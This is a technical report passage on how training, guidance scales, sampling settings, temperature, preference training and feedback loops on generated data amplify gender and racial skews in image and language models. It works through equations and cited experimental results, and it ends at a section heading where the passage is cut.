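LAION-2B-en has more than 10,000 times as many pictures as CelebA. If Hall and colleagues' finding on dataset size carries over to generators, that much data should reduce amplification for common subjects. But a word that appears in one caption in 100,000 has only about 23,000 pictures in LAION-2B-en, less than half the number in the CIFAR-100 training set. For such a word, a web-scale model may resemble the small experiments more than its total data suggests, though it can also learn from related words.

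Small experiments can still be relevant to large models. In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, amplification depends on the number of features and parameters per example, and a small model can have the same ratios as a large one. These ratios are hard to work out for a real generator because nobody can simply count the useful features in a billion photographs.

The content of the data is a bigger difference. The toy datasets have two groups and usually one planted or measured skew, while web pictures link gender with clothes, settings, jobs and the wording of captions. The models in the depth experiments had no prompts, so those experiments can't show how a network learns to associate "engineer" and "nurse" with different proportions of men and women. Hall and colleagues chose inversion because it is easy to detect, which helps explain why their networks relied on it so early.

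Results from Stable Diffusion are consistent with a training effect but don't measure it. After Seshadri and colleagues' adjustments, an average of 4.35 points remained in version 1.4. This is much smaller than the 12.8 points for the deepest CelebA model, and part of it could come from guidance or the CLIP component. Comparing existing versions of Stable Diffusion wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, because their training data and text encoders also differ.

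## How do guidance and sampling settings magnify a skew?

A generator that has learned the right proportions can still produce the wrong ones, because most image generators don't sample directly from what they learned. They use guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with a null prompt, usually an empty text. The sampler combines them:

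guided prediction = null prediction + w × (prompted prediction − null prediction)

At w = 1 the null predictions cancel, and the sampler follows the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt made. Developers accept this because unguided pictures are often poor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports FID, an error score that compares generated pictures with real ones, for the image generator DiT-XL/2. The score falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at w = 1.5.

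Papers number the guidance scale in two ways. In the convention above, 1 means no extra guidance, and Stable Diffusion's usual default is 7.5. Other papers, including the one by Roos and colleagues, put 1 + w in the formula, so 0 means no extra guidance and the same default would be 6.5. All scales below follow the first convention.

### Raising the odds to a power

Guidance aims to sample from this target distribution:

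p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^w

Here x is a picture and y is the prompt. The first factor is how likely the model is to produce the picture without a prompt, and the second measures how well the picture fits the prompt. At w = 1, the formula gives the distribution the model learned for the prompt. At w = 2, a picture that fits the prompt three times as well as another gets nine times as much weight from the second factor, instead of three.

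To see the effect on groups, suppose p(y | x) has one value, r₁, for every picture of a woman and another, r₂, for every picture of a man. Adding up the pictures in each group gives:

odds of a woman at scale w = (odds without a prompt) × (r₁ / r₂)^w

If the model draws women and men equally often without a prompt, the first factor is 1. The odds at guidance scale w are then the odds at scale 1, raised to the power w.

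| Women at w = 1 | Odds at w = 1 | New scale | New odds | Women at the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 45% | 0.818 to 1 | 7.5 | 0.22 to 1 | about 18% |

In the second case, a model that learned a nearly even split generates more than four men for every woman at Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale. The rule also produces an S-shaped curve like the one Girrbach and colleagues suspected when they compared LAION-400M with Stable Diffusion's outputs.

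When the groups are not equal before prompting, it helps to rewrite the rule in terms of the odds at w = 1:

odds at w = (odds at w = 1) × (odds at w = 1 / odds without a prompt)^(w − 1)

Guidance therefore increases the share of whichever group is more common with the prompt than without it, even if that group is a minority. Suppose women are 60% of the people a model draws without a prompt and 55% of the accountants it draws. Stronger guidance then raises the share of men among the accountants, because the prompt had already raised it from 40% to 45%.

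### Where the rule breaks down

Real models don't follow this rule closely. Under the rule, with equal groups, an occupation's share of women would fall from 30% at w = 1 to about 0.2% at w = 7.5. Women made up 30% of surgeons in the training images that Seshadri and colleagues sampled, but their share in the generated images didn't fall below 16% for any prompt at w = 7.5.

One reason is that a prompt doesn't fit every picture in a group equally well. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) gives the exact formula for the target distribution, which replaces r₁^w and r₂^w with the average of p(y | x)^w in each group. These averages can differ even when both groups fit the prompt equally well on average. Suppose p(y | x) is 0.5 for every picture of a man, while for women it is 0.8 for half the pictures and 0.2 for the other half.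 Both groups average 0.5, so a split that was even before prompting is still even at w = 1. At w = 7.5 the averages are about 0.094 for women and 0.0055 for men, and 94% of the pictures show women. High guidance favors the group with the best-fitting pictures, even if its pictures fit no better on average.

The other reason is that guided sampling doesn't produce its target distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs of this. The sampler applies the guidance formula to noisy pictures at every noise level. Reweighting the distribution of noisy pictures gives a different result from reweighting the distribution of clean pictures and then adding noise, so the final samples don't follow the target distribution.

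Roos and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which 90% of the examples of each digit had that digit's own background colour, which was grey for 9. At a guidance scale of 13, the grey 9s disappeared. Under the simple rule, strong guidance should have made nearly every 9 grey, because grey is common among 9s and rare elsewhere. The researchers explain that guidance pushes each picture away from the average of all the digits, and the average colour is grey. The digits with the most vivid colours, such as red and blue, kept them.

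The effect of guidance also changes during sampling, which the simple rule does not account for. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses prompts whose pictures form several clusters of different sizes. Early on, when the picture is almost pure noise, guidance pulls every sample toward the weighted average of the clusters, which lies closer to the larger ones. Later, the samples separate into clusters. A small cluster still attracts any sample that starts this stage near enough to it, however strong the guidance, but the early pull has left few samples there. In the last stage, guidance makes the pictures within each cluster more alike.

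When Jin and colleagues asked a generator for "a view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts. They didn't measure gender or race, but the same mechanism would make a generator lose a minority group if that group's pictures formed the smaller cluster.

Guidance can skew even an attribute that starts out evenly split. Pfrommer and colleagues predict that guidance draws samples towards the picture the model would make from a starting noise of all zeros. They tested a version of FLUX.2, a recent open image generator, on prompts with two outcomes that were nearly equally likely at w = 1, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. As guidance increased, more of the 512 pictures per prompt shared the outcome of the zero-noise picture, though some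 always showed the other outcome. Their theory also puts a limit on this concentration.

### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim and colleagues separate the effect of guidance from the rest of a model's bias. If Q_w is a group's share of the outputs at scale w and T is its target share, then:

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. Q_ref is the share at a reference scale, which for an ordinary model is w = 1. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model produces 40% at w = 1 and 25% at w = 5. Its model bias is −10 points, its guidance bias at w = 5 is −15 points, and its total bias is −25 points.

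With a target of equal shares, as in this example, the model bias includes any skew the model copied from its data.

Their clearest test again used coloured digits, this time in red and green. The training share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about two percentage points. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two thirds of that widening occurred between the two lowest scales. Guidance therefore caused most of the amplification in this small model.

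The researchers then guided the same generator with a classifier, an older method in which a separate network estimates p(y | x). A classifier trained on the original digits pushed the colours one way, and one trained on digits with the colour proportions reversed pushed them the other way, even though the generator was unchanged.

They also worked out that guidance leaves the groups' shares of the target distribution unchanged if p(y | x) has the same distribution in every group at every noise level. Equal averages are not enough, as the example with 0.8 and 0.2 shows. They call this condition Strong Demographic Parity, a name borrowed from research on classifiers.

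This condition is demanding because it means the prompt can't change the groups' shares at any scale, including w = 1. A model can't meet it if it draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt but has learned that most engineers are men. Kim and colleagues also proved the result only for the target, and could extend it to the actual sampler only for idealised, bell-shaped data.

Approximating the condition still helped. A classifier trained with a penalty for treating women's and men's pictures differently guided a model of celebrity faces at scales from 0 to 13. For smiling faces, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across those scales fell from 20.6 points to 3.5. For blond hair, which is much more strongly linked to gender in the dataset, the gap fell from 39.2 points to 12.4.

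### Why guidance favours men more often

In text-to-image models, guidance affects male-majority and female-majority occupations differently. Kim and colleagues took 25 occupations with US workforce figures, wrote four prompts for each, and compared the share of women in the images at the lowest and highest guidance scales they tested. On FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale w from 1 to 5 increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of the male-majority cases (50 of 52) but only 39.6% of the female-majority ones (19 of 48). Where that share increased, the average gain was 18.2 points in male-majority cases and 13.1 in female-majority ones. Stable Diffusion 3 was more even, with increases in 75.0% of male-majority cases and 70.8% of female-majority ones.

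They trace the asymmetry to the null prompt. On FLUX.2, guidance left the split unchanged where women made up about 63% of the pictures at w = 1, and reduced women's share where it was lower. If the simple rule roughly holds, the share of women that the model associates with no prompt is also about 63%. The table shows what the rule gives at w = 2 for such a model and for one with no lean.

| Women at w = 1 | At w = 2, if the null prompt is 50% women | At w = 2, if it is 63% women |
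|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 55% | 60% | 47% |
| 75% | 90% | 84% |

When the null prompt produces more women than men, guidance pushes harder towards men and can turn a small female majority into a male one.

The researchers inferred the 63% from how the outputs moved, so they tested it by changing the null prompt. When they shifted the null prompt towards men, the point of no change moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The gap between how strongly guidance amplified the two sides shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 on FLUX.2, and from 3.8 to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence that the null prompt causes much of the asymmetry, though more than half of the gap remained on FLUX.2.

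It is unclear why these models lean towards women without a prompt, since their training data are private. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the data or the training. If so, an effort to show more women had the opposite effect on many pictures of workers at the guidance scales people normally use. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the point of no change was on the male side, possibly because men outnumber women in LAION.

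The asymmetry may partly explain why generators in the large audits exaggerated male majorities more consistently than female ones. It may also explain some of the sensitivity to wording. If two neutral prompts for the same occupation fall on opposite sides of the point of no change, stronger guidance pushes the gender ratios of their outputs in opposite directions.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the effect of guidance on racial skew varied by occupation. Guidance increased the largest racial group's share at the expense of a smaller group for authors, did the reverse for singers and scientists, and increased the shares of two groups for photographers.

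### Changing the null prompt

The rewritten rule suggests a remedy. If the null prompt has the same share of women as the prompt itself, the ratio inside the brackets is 1, and raising w changes nothing. StayFair, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, approximates this by using a different null prompt for each occupation. It adds a multiple α of the direction from one gender word to the other:

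new null prompt = old null prompt + α × (direction between "male" and "female")

The direction is the difference between the lists of numbers for the two words, scaled to a standard length. For each occupation, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and searched for the α that kept the share of women as steady as possible across the guidance scales.

The test covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales per model, with 100 pictures for each of three sets of starting noise. On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across the scales fell from an average of 15.9 percentage points to 8.4. Standard scores for image quality and fit to the prompt hardly changed. The table gives the largest distance from an even split at any of the five scales, averaged over occupations.

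| Model | Scales | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 1–5 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved least, probably because its tests began at a guidance scale of 2.5 and missed the lower scales, where most of the change happens. StayFair makes a model's skew steadier but leaves the model bias in place. Even with StayFair, the typical worst case on FLUX.2 was 36 points from even, a split of 86–14.

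StayFair also helps models that have already been debiased. Debiasing methods usually work at one guidance scale, and their effect changes when a user picks another. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for balance at a guidance scale of 7.5 varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, and StayFair cut this to 9.4. Repeating the fine-tuning with randomly chosen scales reduced the variation only to 12.0 points and left the model further from an even split on average.

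The search takes a lot of computation because it needs many test pictures for every occupation. A version that needs less computation estimates α from ten pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3 with unseen prompts, this version reduced the variation from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. When the full search was adapted to four racial groups, it reduced the variation from 20.2 points to 16.0.

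### Steps and added noise

Other sampling settings matter besides guidance. Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed and varied the guidance scale, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds during generation. They measured the share of pictures that followed a known association, such as digits appearing in their usual colour. In one dataset of faces, the association was between age and gender, with 95% of the "young" faces female and 95% of the "old" ones male.

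The same model could reduce or amplify a bias, depending on the sampling settings. The biased share was below its level in the training data at low guidance with few steps, and above that level at high guidance. More steps also raised the share. On one set of digits, changing only the number of steps moved the biased share from 46% to 74%, with little visible difference in digit quality.

In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of sampling steps increased from 6 to 250. The share of women therefore fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Image quality scores levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. There was no figure for the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the test shows that the skew depends on the number of steps, but not whether the model amplifies a skew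 in its training data.

When sampling uses few steps, early numerical errors may push some samples toward rarer outcomes. The later steps would then clean up the image without undoing that shift.

Adding more noise increased the bias on the digits, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more of the rare pictures. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common colour, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave them. The added noise had this effect while the colour was being settled, but made almost no difference earlier or later. The effects of steps and noise also appeared with digits that had two background colours.

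The number of steps affected the bias on the digits only when the sampler added noise, but it affected the bias for the lawyers even without added noise. The study doesn't resolve this difference, so small models may be a poor guide to which setting matters in a large one.

### Which setting shows what the model learned?

The same model can produce 94.9% or 98.7% men depending on its sampling settings, so it isn't obvious which figure to compare with the training data. Roos and colleagues argue for using a very large number of steps, because this follows the model's equations most exactly. But when w is above 1, those equations include guidance, and more steps only apply the guidance more accurately. A fair measure of what the model learned therefore also requires w = 1.

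In theory, adding noise during unguided sampling doesn't change the output distribution, provided the model's predictions are perfect and the steps are small enough. Real predictions are imperfect, so two samplers can produce different distributions however many steps they take, and neither is clearly the correct one.

Researchers also disagree about whether guidance must distort the result. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) shows that for two well-separated clusters in enough dimensions, guided sampling still gives the correct distribution. Guidance speeds up the early movement toward the right cluster, and its effect then fades. In a simulation with 200 dimensions, the guided samples matched the target, but with five dimensions they overshot the centre of the cluster and bunched together. Pictures have many thousands of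 dimensions, so guidance would seem harmless for them.

Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, find that the result depends on the number of clusters. If this number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the distortion persists, because guidance keeps acting until late in the process. They think text prompts may come close to this case because so many are possible. They also made 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the pictures became more alike as guidance increased.

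Both theories assume perfect predictions, and their main results treat each prompt as a single cluster, so they can't predict how guidance changes the split between men and women within one prompt. The FLUX.2 measurements are more direct evidence, and in them the split clearly changed.

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*) made 1,000 Stable Diffusion pictures of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers at each of five guidance scales. Lower scales reduced the majority's share, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. Testing at w = 1 can also be hard because image quality drops at the lowest scales, and a classifier may mislabel more of the faces in poor pictures. *Stay Fair!* left those scales out of its Stable Diffusion tests because of the drop in quality.

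## Do language models amplify biases too?

Language models can amplify biases, but the evidence is more mixed than for image generators. In the most direct comparison of a language model with its own training text, the model amplified a skew towards men before fine-tuning and mostly shifted towards women afterwards. Sampling at a low temperature and training on preferences between responses are both common, and either can magnify a skew.

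### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, written T, is a setting that divides the scores before this conversion. At T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. For any two tokens:

odds at temperature T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature T below 1 raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T, which is greater than 1. If a model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5, they become 2.25 to 1, or about 69% to 31%. Strong guidance also raises the odds to a power above 1 in an image generator that draws both groups equally often without a prompt.

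| Temperature | Share that starts at 60% | Share that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57% | 81% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 88% | Over 99.9% |

As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). The right-hand column shows why a high temperature rarely removes a strong skew. *B-score* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o still favoured the digit 7 across 1,000 separate queries, even at a temperature of 1.5.

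The rule applies to one token at a time, but several words can determine a character's gender, so the share of women across whole stories may not follow it. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of the stories at T = 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding.

That small change in the average could hide large changes for individual prompts. Greedy decoding gives the same story every time, so each prompt produces either only women or only men. One prompt might go from 60% women at T = 1 to 100%, and another from 40% to zero, leaving the average unchanged.

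Other studies differ on how much temperature matters. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether models associate places with men or women and found that temperature had little effect on most of them. But in one model, a low temperature turned nearly equal probabilities for "man" and "woman" into a much larger gap. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that greedy decoding gave disproportionately high bias ratios in GPT-2, an older model.

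### When the order of writing matters

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, so the sampler has to choose which blanks to fill first. The default sampler of LLaDA, an open model of this kind, draws a token for every blank and keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities. If it draws the less likely pronoun, it is more likely to discard it and draw again later.

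Che and colleagues show that this never lowers the odds of the likelier option. They estimate that it multiplies those odds by about 2.3 in LLaDA, enough to reduce the less likely option from 40% to 22%.

They then compared the gender probabilities inside the model with the stories it wrote. Across the 60 occupations, the default sampler raised the gender odds to a power of about 1.8, whereas exact sampling would give a power of 1. The test's temperature of 0.5 caused part of this excess. Choosing which blanks to fill independently of the drawn tokens lowered the power by 0.28.

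The order in which the model filled in words also skewed its stories towards men. The model assigned a 66% probability to a manager being a woman, but only 21% of the manager stories written with the default sampler were about a woman. When the model starts with the blanks it is most confident about, it tends to write a setting that suits a male character before it writes any pronoun. For occupations where the model's probabilities were nearly even between men and women, men's share of the stories rose from 55% when LLaDA wrote one token per step to 80% when it wrote four.

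Che and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing the character's gender first, from either the model's own probabilities or a chosen target, and then using the sampler to generate the rest. With a 50–50 target, the gender split was within 1.4 percentage points of even.

### How preference training changes the odds

Most chat models go through preference training after they learn from web text. People or other models compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give a higher score, or reward, to the preferred response. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two responses, the usual formula is:

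P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With a reward gap of 0.2, response 1 wins about 55% of comparisons, which is only slightly better than chance.

The language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. Beta, written β, sets the strength of that penalty. Training aims to maximise:

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

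For two responses, the best solution is:

new odds = original odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

With a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A response that the original model gave 55% of the time would then appear about 90% of the time, so a slight preference in the comparisons can heavily skew the outputs.

Unlike a low temperature, preference training can favour the less common option if the reward model prefers it. This can make the outputs more balanced or reverse the original skew. For example, the same reward gap would raise a 20% option to 65%.

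The formula describes the end point of training, but developers may stop before reaching it. Rewards also depend on many features of a response.

### Small biases in preference data

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how much of a preference dataset has to link an irrelevant trait with quality for amplification to occur. They trained reward models on datasets in which 0%, 3% or 5% of the pairs had the word "AI" in the preferred response but not in the rejected one. The remaining pairs came from HH-RLHF, a standard preference dataset. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, and found that amplification emerged at 5%.

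One likely reason is that a pair provides little evidence about a trait when both responses have it or neither does, so a few consistent pairs can provide most of the evidence. But the researchers planted this link, and the trait was a single word, so the 5% figure isn't a general threshold for social biases.

Ordinary reward models can also change a model's style. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on preferences labelled by three reward models, with β at 0.1. The table gives averages for Gemma's responses to a standard set of questions.

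| | Before training | GRM | FsfairX | INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 1,323 | 1,538 | 1,612 | 1,669 |
| Paragraph breaks | 7.8 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Bold markers | 14.8 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Length and bold text increased with all three reward models, but the number of paragraphs rose clearly only with GRM. The reward models' preferences between pairs of responses don't fully predict these changes. INF preferred the response with more exclamation marks in 65% of the pairs that differed, yet the model trained with it used slightly fewer of them. INF preferred the longer response only 51% of the time, but length increased most with INF. The length percentage reflects only how often the longer response won, not how much longer it was.

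The baseline is the model before preference training, so the results don't show amplification relative to its original training data. Some of the extra length may also have been useful.

### Comparing a model with its own training text

Few studies compare a language model's outputs with the text it learned from, partly because many developers keep that text private. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made the largest such comparison in this report, *How Far Can Bias Go?*, using OLMo 7B, whose training dataset, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men.

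They then generated more than 3 million responses from three versions of the model: the base model, one fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, and one that also had preference training.

| | Average change in women's share from Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After fine-tuning | +10.5 points | 21 points |
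| After preference training | +27.1 points | 25 points |

The base model amplified the skew towards men. After preference training, the average distance from an even split was the same as in Dolma, but the model showed women more often than men in most occupations. Like measure A for images, this distance can stay the same even when the skew reverses.

Some of the base model's amplification may come from how the researchers counted. They discarded responses that contained words for both men and women, which can exaggerate a skew. Suppose each response mentions two people, and each has a 25% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 6.25% of responses and both are men in 56.25%, so women account for only 10% of the remaining responses.

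The corpus count has a different problem. It can pair an occupation with a pronoun that refers to someone else, as in "She went to see the doctor". Wang and Russakovsky had noted this problem in their rougher comparison of FitBERT with Wikipedia. The prompts also differed between versions of the model. The base model completed sentences while the other two answered requests, so the change after fine-tuning includes the effect of different prompts.

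Temperature and other sampling settings had little effect on women's average share. Together with the type of prompt, they explained less than 3% of its variation. This analysis could miss settings that raised women's share in some occupations and lowered it in others.

The preference data may explain the shift towards women. Both the accepted and rejected answers mentioned men more often, but the average imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Preference training depends on the difference between the two, so data that lean towards men overall can still push a model towards women. Thaler and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it by changing the data.

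A newer model shows a similar shift. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after further training on tasks with checkable answers. If half of the base model's stories about an occupation were about women, these increases would raise the share to about 70%, 73% and 76%. The uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap, so the rise over the base model is clearer than the increase from one stage to the next.

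The fine-tuning data don't explain the rise. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. Preference training can't explain it either, since the largest increase came before that stage.

The stereotypes also persisted, with secretaries and nurses still the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. Lower temperatures made characters more likely to be women, which fits the temperature rule if women were already the more likely choice in many of the stories. Gadhia and colleagues compared the outputs with US labour statistics but not with the base model's training text, so their results can't show whether the base model amplified a skew in that text.

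### Comparing models with survey data

Other studies ask whether models exaggerate differences between groups in the real world. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared 10 open models with three US surveys covering race and marijuana use, race and diabetes, and sex and income. The method divides the gap between two groups into three effects. For race and diabetes, they are:

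- direct effect: the difference that remains between people of the same age, sex, education, income, weight and exercise habits
- indirect effect: the difference that arises through education, income, weight and exercise
- spurious effect: the difference that arises because the groups differ in other ways, such as age, that race doesn't cause

In the survey, the direct effect raised the diabetes rate of Black and Hispanic respondents by 5.7 percentage points relative to White respondents, and the indirect effect raised it by 2.7 points. The spurious effect lowered it by 5.2 points because these respondents were younger on average, leaving a total gap of about 3.2 points.

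Plečko measured each effect three times, each time having the model generate more of the information about each person. This gave 27 measurements per model. An effect counted as amplified if it had the same direction as in the survey but was larger, dampened if it was smaller, and reversed if its direction changed.

| | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of the 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 15% | 44% | 33% |
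| Dampened | 30% | 59% | 47% |
| Reversed | 7% | 44% | 20% |

The figures of 15% to 44% are therefore the shares of effects that the models amplified, and don't measure how much larger those effects became. The percentages all match fractions of 27, which suggests that they include every effect, although Plečko describes them as covering only effects that disadvantage the protected group in reality.

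Counting effects this way gives equal weight to large and negligible ones. In the marijuana survey, the indirect effect was only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7, so the classification of a model's version of it could depend on chance.

A reversal can also be harmful. In the survey, the direct effect lowered marijuana use among Black and Hispanic people by 3.8 points. When Google's Gemma 3 27B generated people's education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect raised use by 4.3 points. The model had introduced a stereotype that the survey data contradicted. A count of amplified effects would not include this reversal.

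### Do models exaggerate human biases?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that studies typically find stronger biases in language models than in the training data or the people who produced it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five studies to show that language models amplify biases, which is too narrow a base for a claim about language models in general. One of the five, the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, tested image generators. Another reports amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions, which supports the claim for that kind of task. A third found that several models judged speakers of African American English more harshly. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the stereotypes behind those judgements were more negative than any that people now willingly express. This compares the models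 with what people admit to, which may understate people's biases.

The fourth study found that GPT-4o's attitudes shifted after it wrote an essay for or against a public figure, and that the size of the shift depended on whether it was free to choose which essay to write. The fifth, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), reports 13 experiments on whether models judge people's character from their faces. GPT-4o did, but the experiments mainly tested whether models share this human bias, not whether they exaggerate it.

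Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 language models with unfinished sentences such as "We are". Nearly all the base models and some of the fine-tuned ones produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, a pattern the researchers call similar to that of humans.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that preference training can teach a model to give unbiased answers while leaving the underlying associations in place. The OLMo results partly fit this, because women's share rose while the occupational stereotypes remained.

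## Do biases grow when models train on generated data?

Biases can grow when models train on generated data, but they don't always. People post generated text and images on the web, and developers collect them with other web data to train new models. If each model slightly exaggerates a skew in its training data, the skew grows with each generation. A steady supply of human data limits this growth, and repeated training on generated data sometimes weakens or reverses a skew instead.

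Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer's choice of sites affects how much generated text a training set contains.

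### A loop with and without human data

Suppose men are 60% of the engineers in a set of human-made pictures, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and every model multiplies the odds in its training data by 1.5. The first model draws 69% men. If the second model learns only from the first one's pictures, it draws 77%. The odds in the nth model's pictures are:

1.5 × 1.5ⁿ

Now suppose that half of each later training set is fresh human data, still with 60% men, and the other half comes from the latest model. The second model then learns from a mixture with about 65% men and draws 73% men.

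| Model | Men in outputs, generated data only | Men in outputs, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69% | 69% |
| 2nd | 77% | 73% |
| 3rd | 84% | 75% |
| 5th | 92% | 76% |
| 10th | 99% | 76% |

Without human data, the share of men approaches 100%. When half the data is human, the share stops at 76%, where the fresh human data exactly offsets the model's exaggeration. Keeping the old pictures in the dataset would slow the approach to that limit but not change it.

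*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports growth like that in the middle column. When a medical image generator trained on generated images, the share of men rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation. The odds roughly doubled, which means they grew by an average factor of about 1.2 per generation.

### When is a loop stable?

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a feedback loop can amplify a bias. Their model learns to produce an output y, such as a tag, for an input x, such as a photograph. The first model learns from human-labelled examples. In each later round, the dataset gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The inputs always come from the same distribution, so the model affects the tags but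 not which photographs people take.

Their result depends on a condition called uniform faithfulness. Let φ be a measure of bias, such as 1 if the tag is "woman" and 0 if it isn't. A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if the average of φ in a model's outputs is expected to be within δ of its average in the training data. This must hold for any pattern of labels on those inputs, because the labels change from round to round. If δ also doesn't grow as the dataset does, the expected difference between the model's bias and that of the original human data never exceeds:

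δ(m + k)/m

The bound follows from looking at a loop that has settled, where the skew no longer changes between rounds. Suppose the training data are b points more skewed than the human data. The model adds at most δ points, so its outputs are at most b + δ points more skewed than the human data. Generated examples are a fraction k/(m + k) of the new training data, so b ≤ (b + δ)k/(m + k), which simplifies to b ≤ δk/m. The outputs are therefore at most δk/m + δ points more skewed than the human data.

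The bound is 2δ if half of the new examples are human and 5δ if a fifth are. In the engineer example, the model adds at most about 10 points, so the bound is 20 points. The actual limit is 16 points above the human data.

A model that has learned its data well and samples from what it learned has a small δ, but a model that always picks the most likely answer may not. Taori and Hashimoto imagine ambiguous photographs of female health workers, with 67% tagged as nurses and the rest as doctors. If a model gives every new photograph the more likely tag, 83% of the photographs in an equal mixture of old and new are tagged as nurses. If the model samples its tags instead, the share stays at 67%.

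Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they pick the most likely label. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, its answers on ambiguous images tend to occur in about the same proportions as those labels. This is a conjecture based on experiments, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

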